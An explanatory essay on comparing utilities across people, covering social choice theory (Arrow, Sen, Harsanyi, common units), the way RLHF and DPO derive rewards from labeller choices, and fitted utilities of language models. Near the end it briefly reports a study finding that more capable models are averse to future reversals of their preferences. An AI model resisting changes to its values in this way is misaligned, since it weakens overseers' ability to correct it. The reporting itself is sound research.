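Pivato represents such judgements as an incomplete ranking of states, each of which combines a mind with a set of circumstances. In his 2009 paper, he requires the ranking to respect each mind's own preferences about its circumstances and to meet a minimal standard of comparability. Whatever circumstances Ana is in, there must be some in which Ben would be at least as well off as she is, and others in which he would be no better off. These circumstances may be extreme, and the ranking can leave everything in between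 unsettled. Hausman's argument about rankings allows comparisons of level only at the top and bottom, whereas Pivato allows them wherever the difference is clear enough. Pivato can do this because he does not assume that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences.

Pivato argues that people already compare different minds when they think about their own lives. A woman who says she enjoys playing the piano more now than she did as a teenager is comparing herself with someone who had different tastes and beliefs. Anyone deciding whether to have psychotherapy or get an education has to compare several people she might become. Pivato thinks that if people can make these comparisons, they can probably make some comparisons with others too. He also shows how to join many local rankings into a general one, if each person can accurately compare minds similar to her own and the local rankings are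 consistent with one another.

A sceptic could reply that the pianist judges her teenage enjoyment from memory, with her present mind, and cannot go back to check. The same doubt applies to comparing today's headache with yesterday's. Someone who rejects every comparison that depends on memory will have trouble making sense of ordinary planning.

A ranking of states compares levels, but the case for transfers requires comparisons of units. In 1970, Sen suggested an approximate method for comparing units. He asked whether Nero's gain in welfare when Rome burned outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can say that it did not without knowing exactly how much weight each person's utility should have. We can allow a range of weights and accept a comparison only if it holds for all of them, much as Mandler does with concave utility functions.

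Suppose we assume only that a unit on Ben's scale is worth between half a unit and two units on Ana's. We then can't tell whether the £9,000 transfer from Ben to Ana raises total utility, because she gains 1 unit and his loss is worth between 0.29 and 1.17 of her units. If instead Ana has £1,000, Ben has £400,000 and £3,000 moves from him to her, she again gains 1 unit, but he loses only 0.075 of a unit on his own scale. This transfer raises the total unless one of his units is worth more than 13 of hers.

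Robbins's caste member could still insist on a ratio higher than 13, and neither Ana's choices nor Ben's would refute him. To exclude such ratios, we have to rely on the similarity of human bodies and behaviour, or on a moral commitment to equal treatment. Pivato thinks rough comparisons are enough to decide many public questions, such as whether to transfer wealth from the very rich to the destitute, and whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

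He leaves open why some comparisons remain unsettled. There may be a complete ranking that people know only in part, in which case better psychology might one day settle the £9,000 transfer. Or there may be no fact about who is better off when the difference is unclear, so people would have to decide about the transfer on other grounds.

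## What a social ranking needs to know, and where a common unit could come from

A planner can combine people's rankings, as an election does, without comparing one person's utility with another's. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings can meet a short list of conditions that seem modest. Economists have since worked out what else a planner would need to know about people's utilities to escape his result, but they have written much less about where that knowledge could come from.

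### Arrow's theorem

Combining people's rankings by majority vote on each pair of options can produce a cycle instead of a ranking, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Suppose Ana ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Carla ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Arrow asked whether any other method would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in their modern form:

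- Unrestricted domain: the method works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences society always adopts.

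If there are more than two options, no method satisfies all five.

The independence condition excludes many familiar voting methods, including the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to last place, B drops to 9 points and loses to A, although no voter has changed their mind about whether A or B is better. The Borda count in effect gives each step down a ranking the same value for every voter, although a ranking provides no basis for doing so.

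Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference. He thought that even if economists could measure it, it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. Most economists had taken a similar view from Robbins.

### Sen's diagnosis

In 1970 Sen traced the impossibility to this shortage of information. In his framework, the method starts from people's utilities instead of their rankings, and the social ranking must pass the invariance test. Arrow's theorem still holds if the test allows any increasing transformation of each person's utilities separately. Allowing fewer transformations gives the method more information to use.

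Sen (1999) recalls in his Nobel lecture that the impossibility survives even if each person has a cardinal utility, as long as utilities cannot be compared between people. Roberts (2006) explains why in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. Comparing two of Ana's utility differences involves at least three options, but the independence condition lets the method consider only two at a time. If her utilities for those two are 10 and 6, a positive affine transformation can turn them into 1 and 0, or into 1,000 and 3, so her cardinal utility for two options contains no more information than her ranking of them.

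### One choice and three rules

Suppose policy X gives Ana a utility of 10 and Ben 2, while policy Y gives Ana 6 and Ben 5. A planner could choose the policy with the larger sum, as utilitarians recommend. She could choose the one better for whoever is worst off. Economists associate this rule with the philosopher John Rawls, although he applied it to goods such as income and opportunities instead of utility. Or she could multiply the two utilities and choose the policy with the larger product, a rule based on John Nash's theory of bargaining.

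| Change to the numbers | Sum | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X (12 to 11) | Y (5 to 2) | Y (30 to 20) |
| Double Ben's | Y (16 to 14) | Y (6 to 4) | Y (60 to 40) |
| Add 10 to Ben's | X (22 to 21) | X (10 to 6) | X (120 to 90) |
| Take the square root of everyone's | Y (4.7 to 4.6) | Y (2.2 to 1.4) | Y (5.5 to 4.5) |

The sum depends on how Ben's units compare with Ana's, so doubling his numbers reverses the result. Adding 10 to his numbers raises both totals equally, so the result stays the same. The worst-off rule depends on whether Ben is below Ana, so adding 10 to his numbers or quadrupling them reverses its result. But it gives the same result if the same increasing transformation, such as taking square roots, is applied to both people's numbers. The product gives the same result after any change of units, because the multiplier appears on both sides of the comparison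 and cancels, but adding 10 to Ben's numbers changes its result.

The sum therefore requires unit comparisons, and the worst-off rule requires level comparisons. Roberts reports stronger results showing that a planner with only one kind of comparison has few other rules to choose from. In 1977 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that if people's units are comparable but nothing else is, every method that satisfies Arrow's other conditions ranks options by a weighted sum of utilities, though it may break ties in some other way. If the method must also treat people alike (anonymity), the weights are equal.

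If only utility levels can be compared between people, the social ranking has to follow the utility of a single person in each state. Anonymity requires the method to pick that person by position, such as the worst off, the best off or the one in the middle. Choosing the worst off also requires that people with lower utility count for at least as much as people with higher utility.

Voting by grades relies on level comparisons too. If everyone means the same by "good" and "acceptable", a method that ranks options by their median grade can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But if Ana's "acceptable" might mean the same as Ben's "good", the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies.

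A social ranking can be made without either kind of comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a rule that counts how many people fall below a fixed level of welfare, such as a poverty line. The rule requires only a zero that means the same for everyone. It ignores how far below the line people are, but it satisfies Arrow's conditions if one person's preferences break the ties.

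Even a planner who can compare both levels and units of utility cannot demand a larger total gain for each further unit of inequality as the gap widens. In Roberts's example, she considers utilities of 10 and 10 exactly as good as 8 and 14. Halving all the numbers and adding 5 turns the second pair into 9 and 12, while doubling them and subtracting 10 turns it into 6 and 18. Both changes leave the first pair at 10 and 10, and neither affects comparisons of levels or units, so she must consider all four pairs equally good.

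She also cannot favour the badly off by adding the square roots of people's utilities unless she knows which level of utility counts as zero. That rule selects policy Y in the example, but it selects X if we add 10 to everyone's numbers.

### The product and its benchmark

The product seems to need no comparisons between people, since any change of units leaves its ranking the same. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Welfarist Control Design* that the product avoids Arrow's theorem by relaxing independence. The planner may look at one fixed benchmark outcome as well as the two options she is comparing, and she multiplies people's gains over that benchmark.

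In the example, the benchmark was an outcome with a utility of 0 for both Ana and Ben. If we add 10 to Ben's scale, his benchmark also rises to 10, so his gains stay the same and Y still has the larger product. The table shows a reversal only because it kept Ben's benchmark at 0. But the planner has to justify the benchmark, because the choice can change the ranking. If the benchmark gives Ana 5 and Ben 0, policy X has a product of 5 × 2 = 10 and policy Y has a product of 1 × 5 = 5, so X ranks higher.

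Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, apply these ideas to solar panels. When a local grid cannot take all the power that households could generate, the operator has to decide whose output to cut. Matt and colleagues think an operator has no good grounds for assuming that a kilowatt is worth the same to every household. Suppose one household could generate 4 kW and another 8 kW, and the grid can take 6 kW:

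| Rule | Smaller system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total output | any split of the 6 kW | any split of the 6 kW |
| Smallest loss for whoever loses most | 1 kW | 5 kW |
| Largest product of outputs | 3 kW | 3 kW |
| Same fraction of potential output | 2 kW | 4 kW |

Matt and colleagues favour the last rule, which the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed. It resembles the zero-one rule, except that the planner chooses the top and bottom of each scale. One reason they give is that, under the product rule, a grid expansion meant to benefit a household can leave it with less, which would discourage investment. Their rule does not require comparing what a kilowatt is worth to different people, but the operator must decide what each household could claim if it did not have to share, and the least it should get.

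### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi reached a weighted sum by another route. He supposed that everyone's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that society's preferences satisfy them too. His only link between the two is Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. He proved that society must then rank lotteries by

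U = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + c,

where each u is one person's expected utility, each a is a weight and c is a constant.

In outline, the proof starts with two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility. Everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too, and its utility can therefore depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between any two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between her utilities from the two. Society's is also halfway, because society maximises expected utility too. The same holds at other odds, so if individual utilities move some fraction of the way from one list to another, social utility moves the same fraction of the way. Social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, because no other function has this property.

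Individual preferences do not determine the weights. If we double Ben's utility numbers, we can halve his weight and get the same social ranking. As Hall and colleagues put it, interpersonal comparisons enter through the weights. If society also prefers any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, the weights must be positive, but Ben's weight can still be any positive number, however small or large.

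Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, raised a different objection that would apply even if everyone agreed on the weights. Harsanyi's theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, and von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are only one convenient way to represent those preferences, so a weighted sum of the utilities need not be a weighted sum of people's welfare.

Whatever weight society gives Dev, the cautious gambler who cares equally about every pound, the formula has to count his step from nothing to £40 and his step from £40 to £100 as equal gains. If his welfare is proportional to his money, the formula adds up a distorted version of it, as a planner does when she adds square roots.

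Harsanyi would not have accepted this description of Dev, but his theorem does not supply the premise linking choices between gambles to strength of preference. Without that premise, the theorem still restricts how society may rank lotteries, but it is not an argument for maximising total welfare.

### A unit outside people's heads

Luce and Raiffa wrote in 1957 that two people seem to have no "outside thing" against which both could measure their utilities. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, propose one. Theirs is a way of transforming social states. For each number t, it turns any state x into another state φₜ(x), which we can think of as x with t more units of an imaginary good. Adding zero units changes nothing, and adding two units and then three has the same effect as adding five. The transformation is a common unit for a group if

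uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i, every state x and every amount t that it is possible to add. Caradonna and Raines call a group's utilities interpersonally comparable when they have a common unit.

Quasilinear utility gives the simplest case. Suppose a town is deciding what kind of park to build, and each resident's utility is the money she has plus a number that depends on the park. Giving every resident another £t raises everyone's utility by t, whichever park the town builds. So for both Ana and Ben, a utility difference of 50 is the amount that £50 would add.

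The imaginary good need not be anything one could buy. If the woman with x apples and y pears has utility ln(xy), multiplying her apples by eᵗ raises her utility by t, so one unit is the same percentage increase in apples whatever amounts she starts with. If her utility is xy, giving her t/y more apples raises it by t, so one unit is half an apple when she has two pears and a quarter of an apple when she has four.

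An imaginary good can serve as the unit only if more of it is always better and adding the same amount of it to two states never changes which one the person prefers. Ordinary apples fail the second condition for this woman. She is indifferent between one apple with four pears and four apples with one pear, but adding an apple to each makes her prefer the bundle with four pears. Doubling the apples in both bundles instead leaves her indifferent.

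Caradonna and Raines prove that every smooth utility function has a unit of this kind, as long as its marginal utilities are never all zero at the same point. They also prove that for any one ranking, a given unit fits only one utility function, apart from an added constant. Choosing a unit therefore means choosing a cardinal scale. A single person's ranking doesn't determine which scale to choose, because the woman's ranking fits both scales, each with its own unit.

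### When people can share a unit

The theory becomes restrictive when several people have to share a unit. Suppose two people rank bundles of x apples and y pears the same way, but one has the utility xy and the other ln(xy). At four apples and two pears, a small change that raises ln(xy) by 0.01 raises xy by about 0.08. No small change from that bundle raises both by the same amount, so these utilities have no common unit.

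The general test uses gradients. A person's gradient at a state, written ∇u, is the list of her marginal utilities there. A common unit requires a direction of change in which everyone's utility rises at a rate of 1. No such direction exists if there are weights, some of which may be negative, that add up to 1 and satisfy

c₁∇u₁ + … + cₙ∇uₙ = 0.

Everyone's utility cannot rise at a rate of 1 at the same time, because the weighted sum of those rates would be c₁ + … + cₙ = 1, and by the equation it is 0. Caradonna and Raines also prove the converse, under a mild condition on how the gradients vary between states: if no state has such weights, the group has a common unit.

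This test is hard to pass only when people's utilities depend on the same things. If Ana cares only about her own goods and Ben cares only about his, we can adjust her goods and his separately until both utilities rise at the same rate. Any two smooth utility functions then pass, so Ana's utility has a common unit with Ben's and also with twice Ben's.

The same freedom allows a common unit to favour one person. In the town, a transformation that gives Ana £1 whenever it gives Ben £10 is a common unit if we divide Ben's utilities by ten. Robbins's caste member, who claimed ten times the satisfaction of a lower caste, could use a unit like this to express his view. The transformation is objective because anyone can verify how much money each person receives. But counting £1 for Ana and £10 for Ben as equal gains is a judgement about Ana and Ben, and the definition permits it just as it permits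 equal treatment.

Caradonna and Raines offer a test of whether a planner can consistently treat a set of utilities as measurements on one scale. They do not claim to have measured what people feel, which would be a stronger claim. Even so, a planner can fail the test, for example by adding xy for one person to ln(xy) for another who has the same tastes over the same bundles.

### From a common unit to a sum

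Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who has people's utilities in a common unit must rank states by the sum of those utilities if she meets four conditions. She uses only the comparisons of gains and losses that the unit supports, satisfies the independence condition, treats people's utilities alike, and prefers any change that benefits someone and harms nobody.

This is close to the result of d'Aspremont and Gevers, but they assumed comparable units and let people have any utilities. Caradonna and Raines consider only groups with a common unit, so they had to check that the result holds for this smaller set of cases. It does, because such a group's utilities can still take any values at any finite list of states.

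Anonymity requires the planner to treat Ana's and Ben's numbers alike, but she can divide Ben's by ten first and still meet that requirement, which limits the protection it gives. A common unit would let her add gains and losses across people. She still could not tell who is worse off, and so could not apply the worst-off rule, because the constant in each person's utility remains arbitrary.

### One group, several units

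A planner who knows only people's rankings may find many possible common units, each of which leads to a different sum of utilities. Suppose Carla and Dev rank lotteries in which both receive the same prize, either nothing, £40 or £100. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for £100, £40 has a utility of 0.4 for Carla and 0.5 for Dev.

One possible unit is the gain from moving a fixed amount of probability from a person's worst prize to their best. This move raises both people's expected utilities equally, so the planner adds them without rescaling. This is relative utilitarianism, which gives everyone's utility the same range, as the zero-one rule does.

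Another unit is a shift of one percentage point of probability from getting nothing to getting £40. This raises Carla's expected utility by 0.004 and Dev's by 0.005, so to make the gains equal, the planner must give Carla's utilities 1.25 times the weight of Dev's. The result is one of Harsanyi's weighted sums. Other shifts in probability that both would welcome can produce different weights.

A third kind of unit is a change that raises the chances of £40 and £100 by the same proportion and lowers the chance of nothing to match. Each person's expected utility rises by that proportion, so the logarithms of their utilities rise equally, and a planner who uses this unit adds logarithms. Adding logarithms ranks lotteries in the same order as multiplying the utilities, so she is using Nash's product with the worst prize as the benchmark.

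The sum and the product, which disagreed about policies X and Y, are therefore sums of utilities in different units. Caradonna and Raines prove that if a group is large and varied enough, every common unit for its preferences between lotteries moves probability in a fixed direction, scales the chances up in this way, or combines the two. Their proof uses additive separability in a new role, to write one person's utility as a sum of other people's. When states differ in two respects and there are three people, this can be done exactly when the three sets of indifference curves pass the hexagon test.

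They present this as a reply to the complaint that Harsanyi's choice of utilities was arbitrary, but it is only a partial reply. In a sufficiently varied group, the squares of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have no common unit, so a planner has a reason not to add squares. But the logarithms of those utilities do have a common unit. The result also does not answer the objection about welfare. Dev's caution still affects his numbers, whichever of these units the planner uses.

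### Two tax reforms

Caradonna and Raines also show that the choice can affect policy. Three households buy two equally priced goods. Reform A taxes the first good and reform B taxes the second. If we scale their figures so that each reform raises £100, the costs to the households are approximately as follows.

| Household | Income | Share spent on first good | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
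| Northgate | £10,000 | 20% | £8.70 | £47.10 |
| Middleton | £10,000 | 50% | £21.70 | £29.40 |
| Southwell | £20,000 | 80% | £69.60 | £23.50 |

Measured in pounds, the reforms cost the same in total. An economist comparing utilities might instead use money-metric utility, the amount of money a household would need at some fixed reference prices to be as well off as it is now. Caradonna and Raines choose reference prices at which the first good costs twice as much as the second. The Southwells buy mostly the first good, so their standard of living is expensive to reproduce at those prices. Each pound they lose counts as £1.67, compared with £1.33 for the Middletons and £1.11 for the Northgates. The total loss is about £155 under A and £131 under B, so B looks better.

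Caradonna and Raines compare this with a common unit defined as a fixed percentage increase in a household's whole basket of goods. That increase costs the Southwells twice as much as it costs either of the other households, so each pound the Southwells lose counts half as much. The weighted loss is about £65 under A and £88 under B, which reverses the ranking.

They call the money-metric total incoherent because the three money-metric utilities have no common unit. At a basket with one unit of each good, the utilities' gradients are (⅔, 1⅓), (1⅓, 1⅓) and (2, 1). Multiplied by 6, −9 and 4, the gradients add up to zero, but the multipliers themselves add up to 1, so the utilities fail the test. This failure is easy to miss because all three utilities are in pounds at the same reference prices.

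The three households also share other units, so A is not necessarily the better reform. One such unit is a change that adds a fixed amount to the square root of the quantity of the second good. On a suitable scale, this change raises each household's utility by a constant amount whatever basket it starts from, so it meets the definition. The unit costs the Southwells the least because they have the least of the second good. If a pound lost by the Northgates counts as £1, a pound lost by the Middletons counts as about £1.26 and one lost by the Southwells as about £1.41. The weighted loss is £135 under A and £118 under B, so B is the better reform by this unit.

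A planner could defend percentage growth as favouring neither good. But it also makes a 1% gain equally important to rich and poor, which is why the result favours A. Someone who accepts that these gains are equally important has a reason to prefer A, with or without the theory of common units.

### No unit, or too many

Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that when people share several units, choosing between them requires further economic or ethical reasons. Their theory does limit the choice. In a varied enough group, a planner selects a unit by choosing a limited number of parameters, whereas without the requirement she could stretch each person's utility in any way she liked. But the tax reforms show that the remaining units can still lead to opposite decisions.

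Some groups have no common unit. In a state from which no change would benefit everyone, nothing can serve as the imaginary good. When selfish people divide a fixed sum of money, every division is such a state, because one person can gain only if another loses. To find a common unit, the planner has to include states with more money to divide, even if none of them is possible.

A common unit can also fail to exist when many people care about the same few features of a state. The unit must then fit everyone's indifference curves at once, which usually imposes more equations than any transformation can satisfy. The theorem about adding utilities does not apply to such a group. The planner could instead compare levels of welfare, measure gains from a benchmark, or accept a range of weights and leave close cases undecided, but each method requires her to know or assume something about people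 that their rankings do not contain.

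## Learning an AI system's objective from comparisons

A company that trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has to decide how much a better answer to one question matters compared with a better answer to another. This is like weighing Ana's gain against Ben's loss, with questions in place of people. Developers usually start with ordinal data by asking people which of two answers is better, then use a formula to turn these choices into utility differences.

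### From choices to rewards

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then show people, called labellers, a prompt (a user's question or request) with two possible answers and ask them to choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to fit a reward function r, which assigns a number to every answer to every prompt. They then train the model to give answers with a higher average reward, while keeping it close to the original model.

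The reward function usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model of wavering choices. With rewards in place of utilities, the probability that a labeller chooses answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Adding a constant to the rewards for one prompt leaves these probabilities the same, but doubling the rewards changes all of them except the 50%. The consistency of people's choices therefore provides a common unit for all prompts, much as just-noticeable differences did for different people. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a related method, uses the same formula without a separate reward function. It calculates an answer's reward from how much more likely the tuned model is than the original model to give that answer.

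Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this unit does not measure importance. Suppose 99% of labellers prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and 99% prefer accurate health advice to dangerous advice. Both improvements get a reward gap of 4.6. If the medical error is subtle and only 70% of labellers choose the accurate advice, the gap for the health advice falls to 0.8, less than a fifth of the gap for the spelling mistake. Savage's example of the boy with the pony and the bicycles raised a similar doubt about choice frequencies.

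Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair of answers, and a single choice cannot show how often people would choose each answer. Fitting a reward function can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs, but the size of each gap then depends on which pairs the function treats as similar.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no tuning method can always find the model a developer would most prefer if its only data are choices between answers to the same prompt. The theorem covers RLHF and DPO, as well as newer methods that allow for strength of preference but estimate it from the same choices.

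The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose one asks for the safe dose of a medicine and the other asks for a birthday poem. The developer can build only two models. Model A gives the better dose and model B writes the better poem. One possible developer cares more about the dose and prefers A, while another cares more about the poem and prefers B. They agree about which dose is better and which poem is better, so labellers who shared either developer's preferences would produce the same data. Any method must then select the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong one for one of them. More data of this kind would not help, because the two developers would agree on every comparison.

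If the developer could build a model that gives the better answer to both prompts, the ordinal data would be enough. The theorem therefore matters only if tuning involves trade-offs between prompts. To test whether it does, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss, which measures how badly the model fits people's choices, on 100 comparisons held out of a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts the loss ended higher than it started. Some of those increases may be due to chance, but tuning evidently does not improve every answer at once.

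### Comparisons across prompts

The paper's subtitle is "Why Alignment Needs Cardinal Human Feedback", where alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend, but the proof supports a narrower conclusion. The two developers agree even about gambles between answers to the same prompt. Labellers could therefore rank such gambles, producing one von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for doses and another for poems, and the theorem would still hold. Doubling every utility on the poem scale would not change any choice between poems. Sen found the same problem when comparing the cardinal utilities of different people.

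Ordinal questions can supply the missing information about how improvements compare across prompts. We can ask the labeller whether she prefers a model with the better dose and the worse poem or one with the worse dose and the better poem. She only has to rank two options, and her answer settles the case in the proof.

Ordinal questions can also reveal how much more one improvement matters than another. In an example from the paper, correcting a medical error is worth 100 and a minor improvement to another answer is worth 0.2. Someone with these values would be indifferent between a model that always makes the minor improvement and one that never makes it but corrects the medical error one time in 500. Her report of indifference would reveal the ratio of 500 to 1 without her stating a magnitude.

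An appendix to the paper proves the general result. Suppose a developer ranks whole models, including random mixtures of them, and her ranking satisfies the axioms of ordering, continuity and independence. Then she ranks models by the sum of their expected rewards over all prompts. The only changes to the reward function that preserve this ranking are multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant and adding a separate constant for each prompt. Neither change affects which of two reward gaps is larger, where each gap is between responses to the same prompt but the two gaps may belong to different prompts. A sufficiently rich ranking of models therefore determines every trade-off that is missing according to the theorem.

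Whitfill and Slocum reply that whole models are hard to compare, and that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two commercial chatbots. But comparing two models that differ on only two or three prompts is much easier, and labellers did this in one of Whitfill and Slocum's own experiments. The main reason to ask people for magnitudes is therefore to save effort, since one numerical answer can replace a series of choices that narrows down the same ratio.

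The appendix result also assumes that the value of a better answer does not depend on the model's other answers. A developer might reject this if, for example, one dangerous answer would make a hospital stop using the product and a second would do little further damage. Comparing whole models could show that her preferences are not additive, but valuing single answers separately could not.

### Asking for payments

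Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for the most they would happily pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one. Five labellers made more than 25,000 of these judgements about answers from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Whitfill and Slocum reported that stating a payment made comparisons take roughly 6–10% longer. In one comparison, the better answer listed several common data structures and the other consisted only of the error message "#NAME?". The labeller valued the difference at 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" adequately, but one was more formal and informative, and the value was 0.13.

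The payment method fits rewards so that their gaps match the stated payments as closely as possible. Whitfill and Slocum prove that it always finds the preferred model if there are enough payments, the payments are accurate and money has constant value. They compared ordinary DPO, which uses only choices, with a version that uses payments.

Whitfill and Slocum first checked whether the payments contained useful information. On comparisons kept out of training, the mean squared error in predicting payments was about 56% lower with the payment method. So the payments follow a pattern that the usual formula misses, although a method trained on payments would also learn any consistent quirks in how labellers state them. They also found that the payments did not follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution that, according to them, the Bradley–Terry model implies. This second check is less convincing,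 because the model describes how often people would choose one of two given answers, not how reward gaps should be distributed across pairs.

In the first experiment, two models gave different answers to three prompts. Labellers chose between the answers to each prompt, stated their payments, and then said which model they preferred overall. Each method chose a mixture of the two models using only the labellers' responses to individual prompts. A method was right if it gave more weight to the model the labeller preferred overall. The payment method was right in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO in 83.3%.

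In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the payment method was right 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%. These add up to more than 100% because both methods counted as right when the labeller was indifferent between the models. If each method always favoured one of the models, 12 of the cases were ties, and in the other 36 the payment method was right 32 times and ordinary DPO 4 times.

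This is the strongest evidence for payments, because it tests them against people's rankings of whole models. However, the labellers had already stated their payments, so some may have added those up to rank the models. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

The second experiment used preferences simulated by another AI model, so the true reward gaps were known. The payment method was given the exact gaps, while ordinary DPO was given only which answer was better. The payment method produced a model with a 50% higher average reward, and it had improved more after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO had after 14,000. Accurate magnitudes are clearly useful, but this experiment could not test whether people can provide them.

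The third experiment used the human payments to tune Mistral-7B, a model from 2023 that is far smaller than today's leading systems.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the answers differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
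| Same, where the answers differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on a set of hard prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The payment method did better on the answers people would pay more for, though it did not get more answers right overall. It did worse on style, which is a reasonable tradeoff if labellers care less about style.

The size of these effects is uncertain. A coin toss would favour the preferred answer half the time, so neither method learned much about which answers people prefer. The results also depended heavily on a setting that controls how close the tuned model stays to the original. At the loosest setting tested, the payment method favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and ordinary DPO 50%. At the tightest, both did so 34% of the time. When answers were weighted by payment, the payment method led at all three settings, but its lead ranged from about 4 to 28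 percentage points.

### Whether payments measure importance

The payments in these experiments were hypothetical, so people could have overstated what they would pay for a better answer. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical payments did not differ greatly from real ones. If everyone overstated every payment by the same proportion, the ranking of models would not change, because all the rewards would be multiplied by the same constant. But the trade-offs would be wrong if people exaggerated more for some kinds of improvement, such as safety, because a high figure seemed the responsible answer.

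People's numerical judgements can also depend on wording. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people rated how harmful various requests were. When they saw the same request in different words, 16.7% gave ratings more than 30 points apart, and one pair of ratings differed by 100 points. Payments may be more stable than these harm ratings because each payment compares two answers directly. The result is still a reason to check whether the same labeller would state a similar payment if the answers were reworded.

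The dataset makes such checks difficult. Only one labeller judged each comparison used in training. On a small set that several labellers judged, they agreed about 67% of the time. Labellers earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for agreement, and such bonuses encourage people to guess what others will say. Whitfill and Slocum sometimes asked labellers to value improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1, so some of the values are not payments.

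To put labellers on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's values by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary. But this would inflate the values of a labeller who happened to see mostly trivial differences, compared with those of someone who saw many serious errors. Putting different people on one scale is part of the problem of combining their objectives.

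The method also assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the labeller. Whitfill and Slocum treat one improvement worth $5 as exactly as good as five improvements worth $1 each. Suppose a labeller has $100 to spend and her utility of money is the square root of the amount she has left. She would pay $19 for an improvement that adds 1 to her utility, since this reduces the square root from 10 to 9, and $75 for one that adds 5. Five of the small improvements would therefore count as $95 and the large one as $75, although she considers them equally good. The distortion is slight for small payments and grows with their size, so it is most serious for the dangerous errors that the method is meant to prioritise.

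We could expose this mistake with an ordinal question, by asking the labeller to choose between a model with the five small improvements and one with the large improvement. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) notes that researchers can also recover money values from choices between two options, by varying the prices and fitting a model of choice. The paper examines whether a single utility function with a constant value of money can reproduce the average dollar judgements of language models that judge options on a person's behalf, and concludes that it cannot. We would therefore still need to check this assumption if we replaced human labellers with a language model.

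### Utilities fitted to a model's own choices

A reward function represents what developers want a model to do. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether trained models have utilities of their own. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty rates falling by 10%. They then asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. Each model answered the same question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders.

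Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model to the replies. In this model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ, with standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a utility difference comes from the consistency of the choices. Because each outcome has its own σ, the formula can fit Savage's boy by giving the pony a large one, though it would fail if he also had to choose between two ponies and always took the better one.

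Several of the main findings are ordinal, meaning that any increasing transformation of the mean utilities would leave them unchanged. Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly predicted 92.0% of its choices between pairs kept out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for random answers. These predictions depend only on which outcome has the higher mean. The largest models' preferences also formed cycles less than 1% of the time. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched their highest-ranked outcome more than 60% of the time.

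Other findings depend on the sizes of the utility differences. Mazeika and colleagues report that more capable models have more similar utilities, by a measure that changes if the gaps between utilities are stretched unevenly. They also report that more capable models are more averse to future reversals of their preferences when the two outcomes are further apart in utility. The containment rule settles only some comparisons of utility differences. Mazeika and colleagues say that preferences determine a utility function only up to "monotonic transformations", so these findings need support from something other than the ranking.

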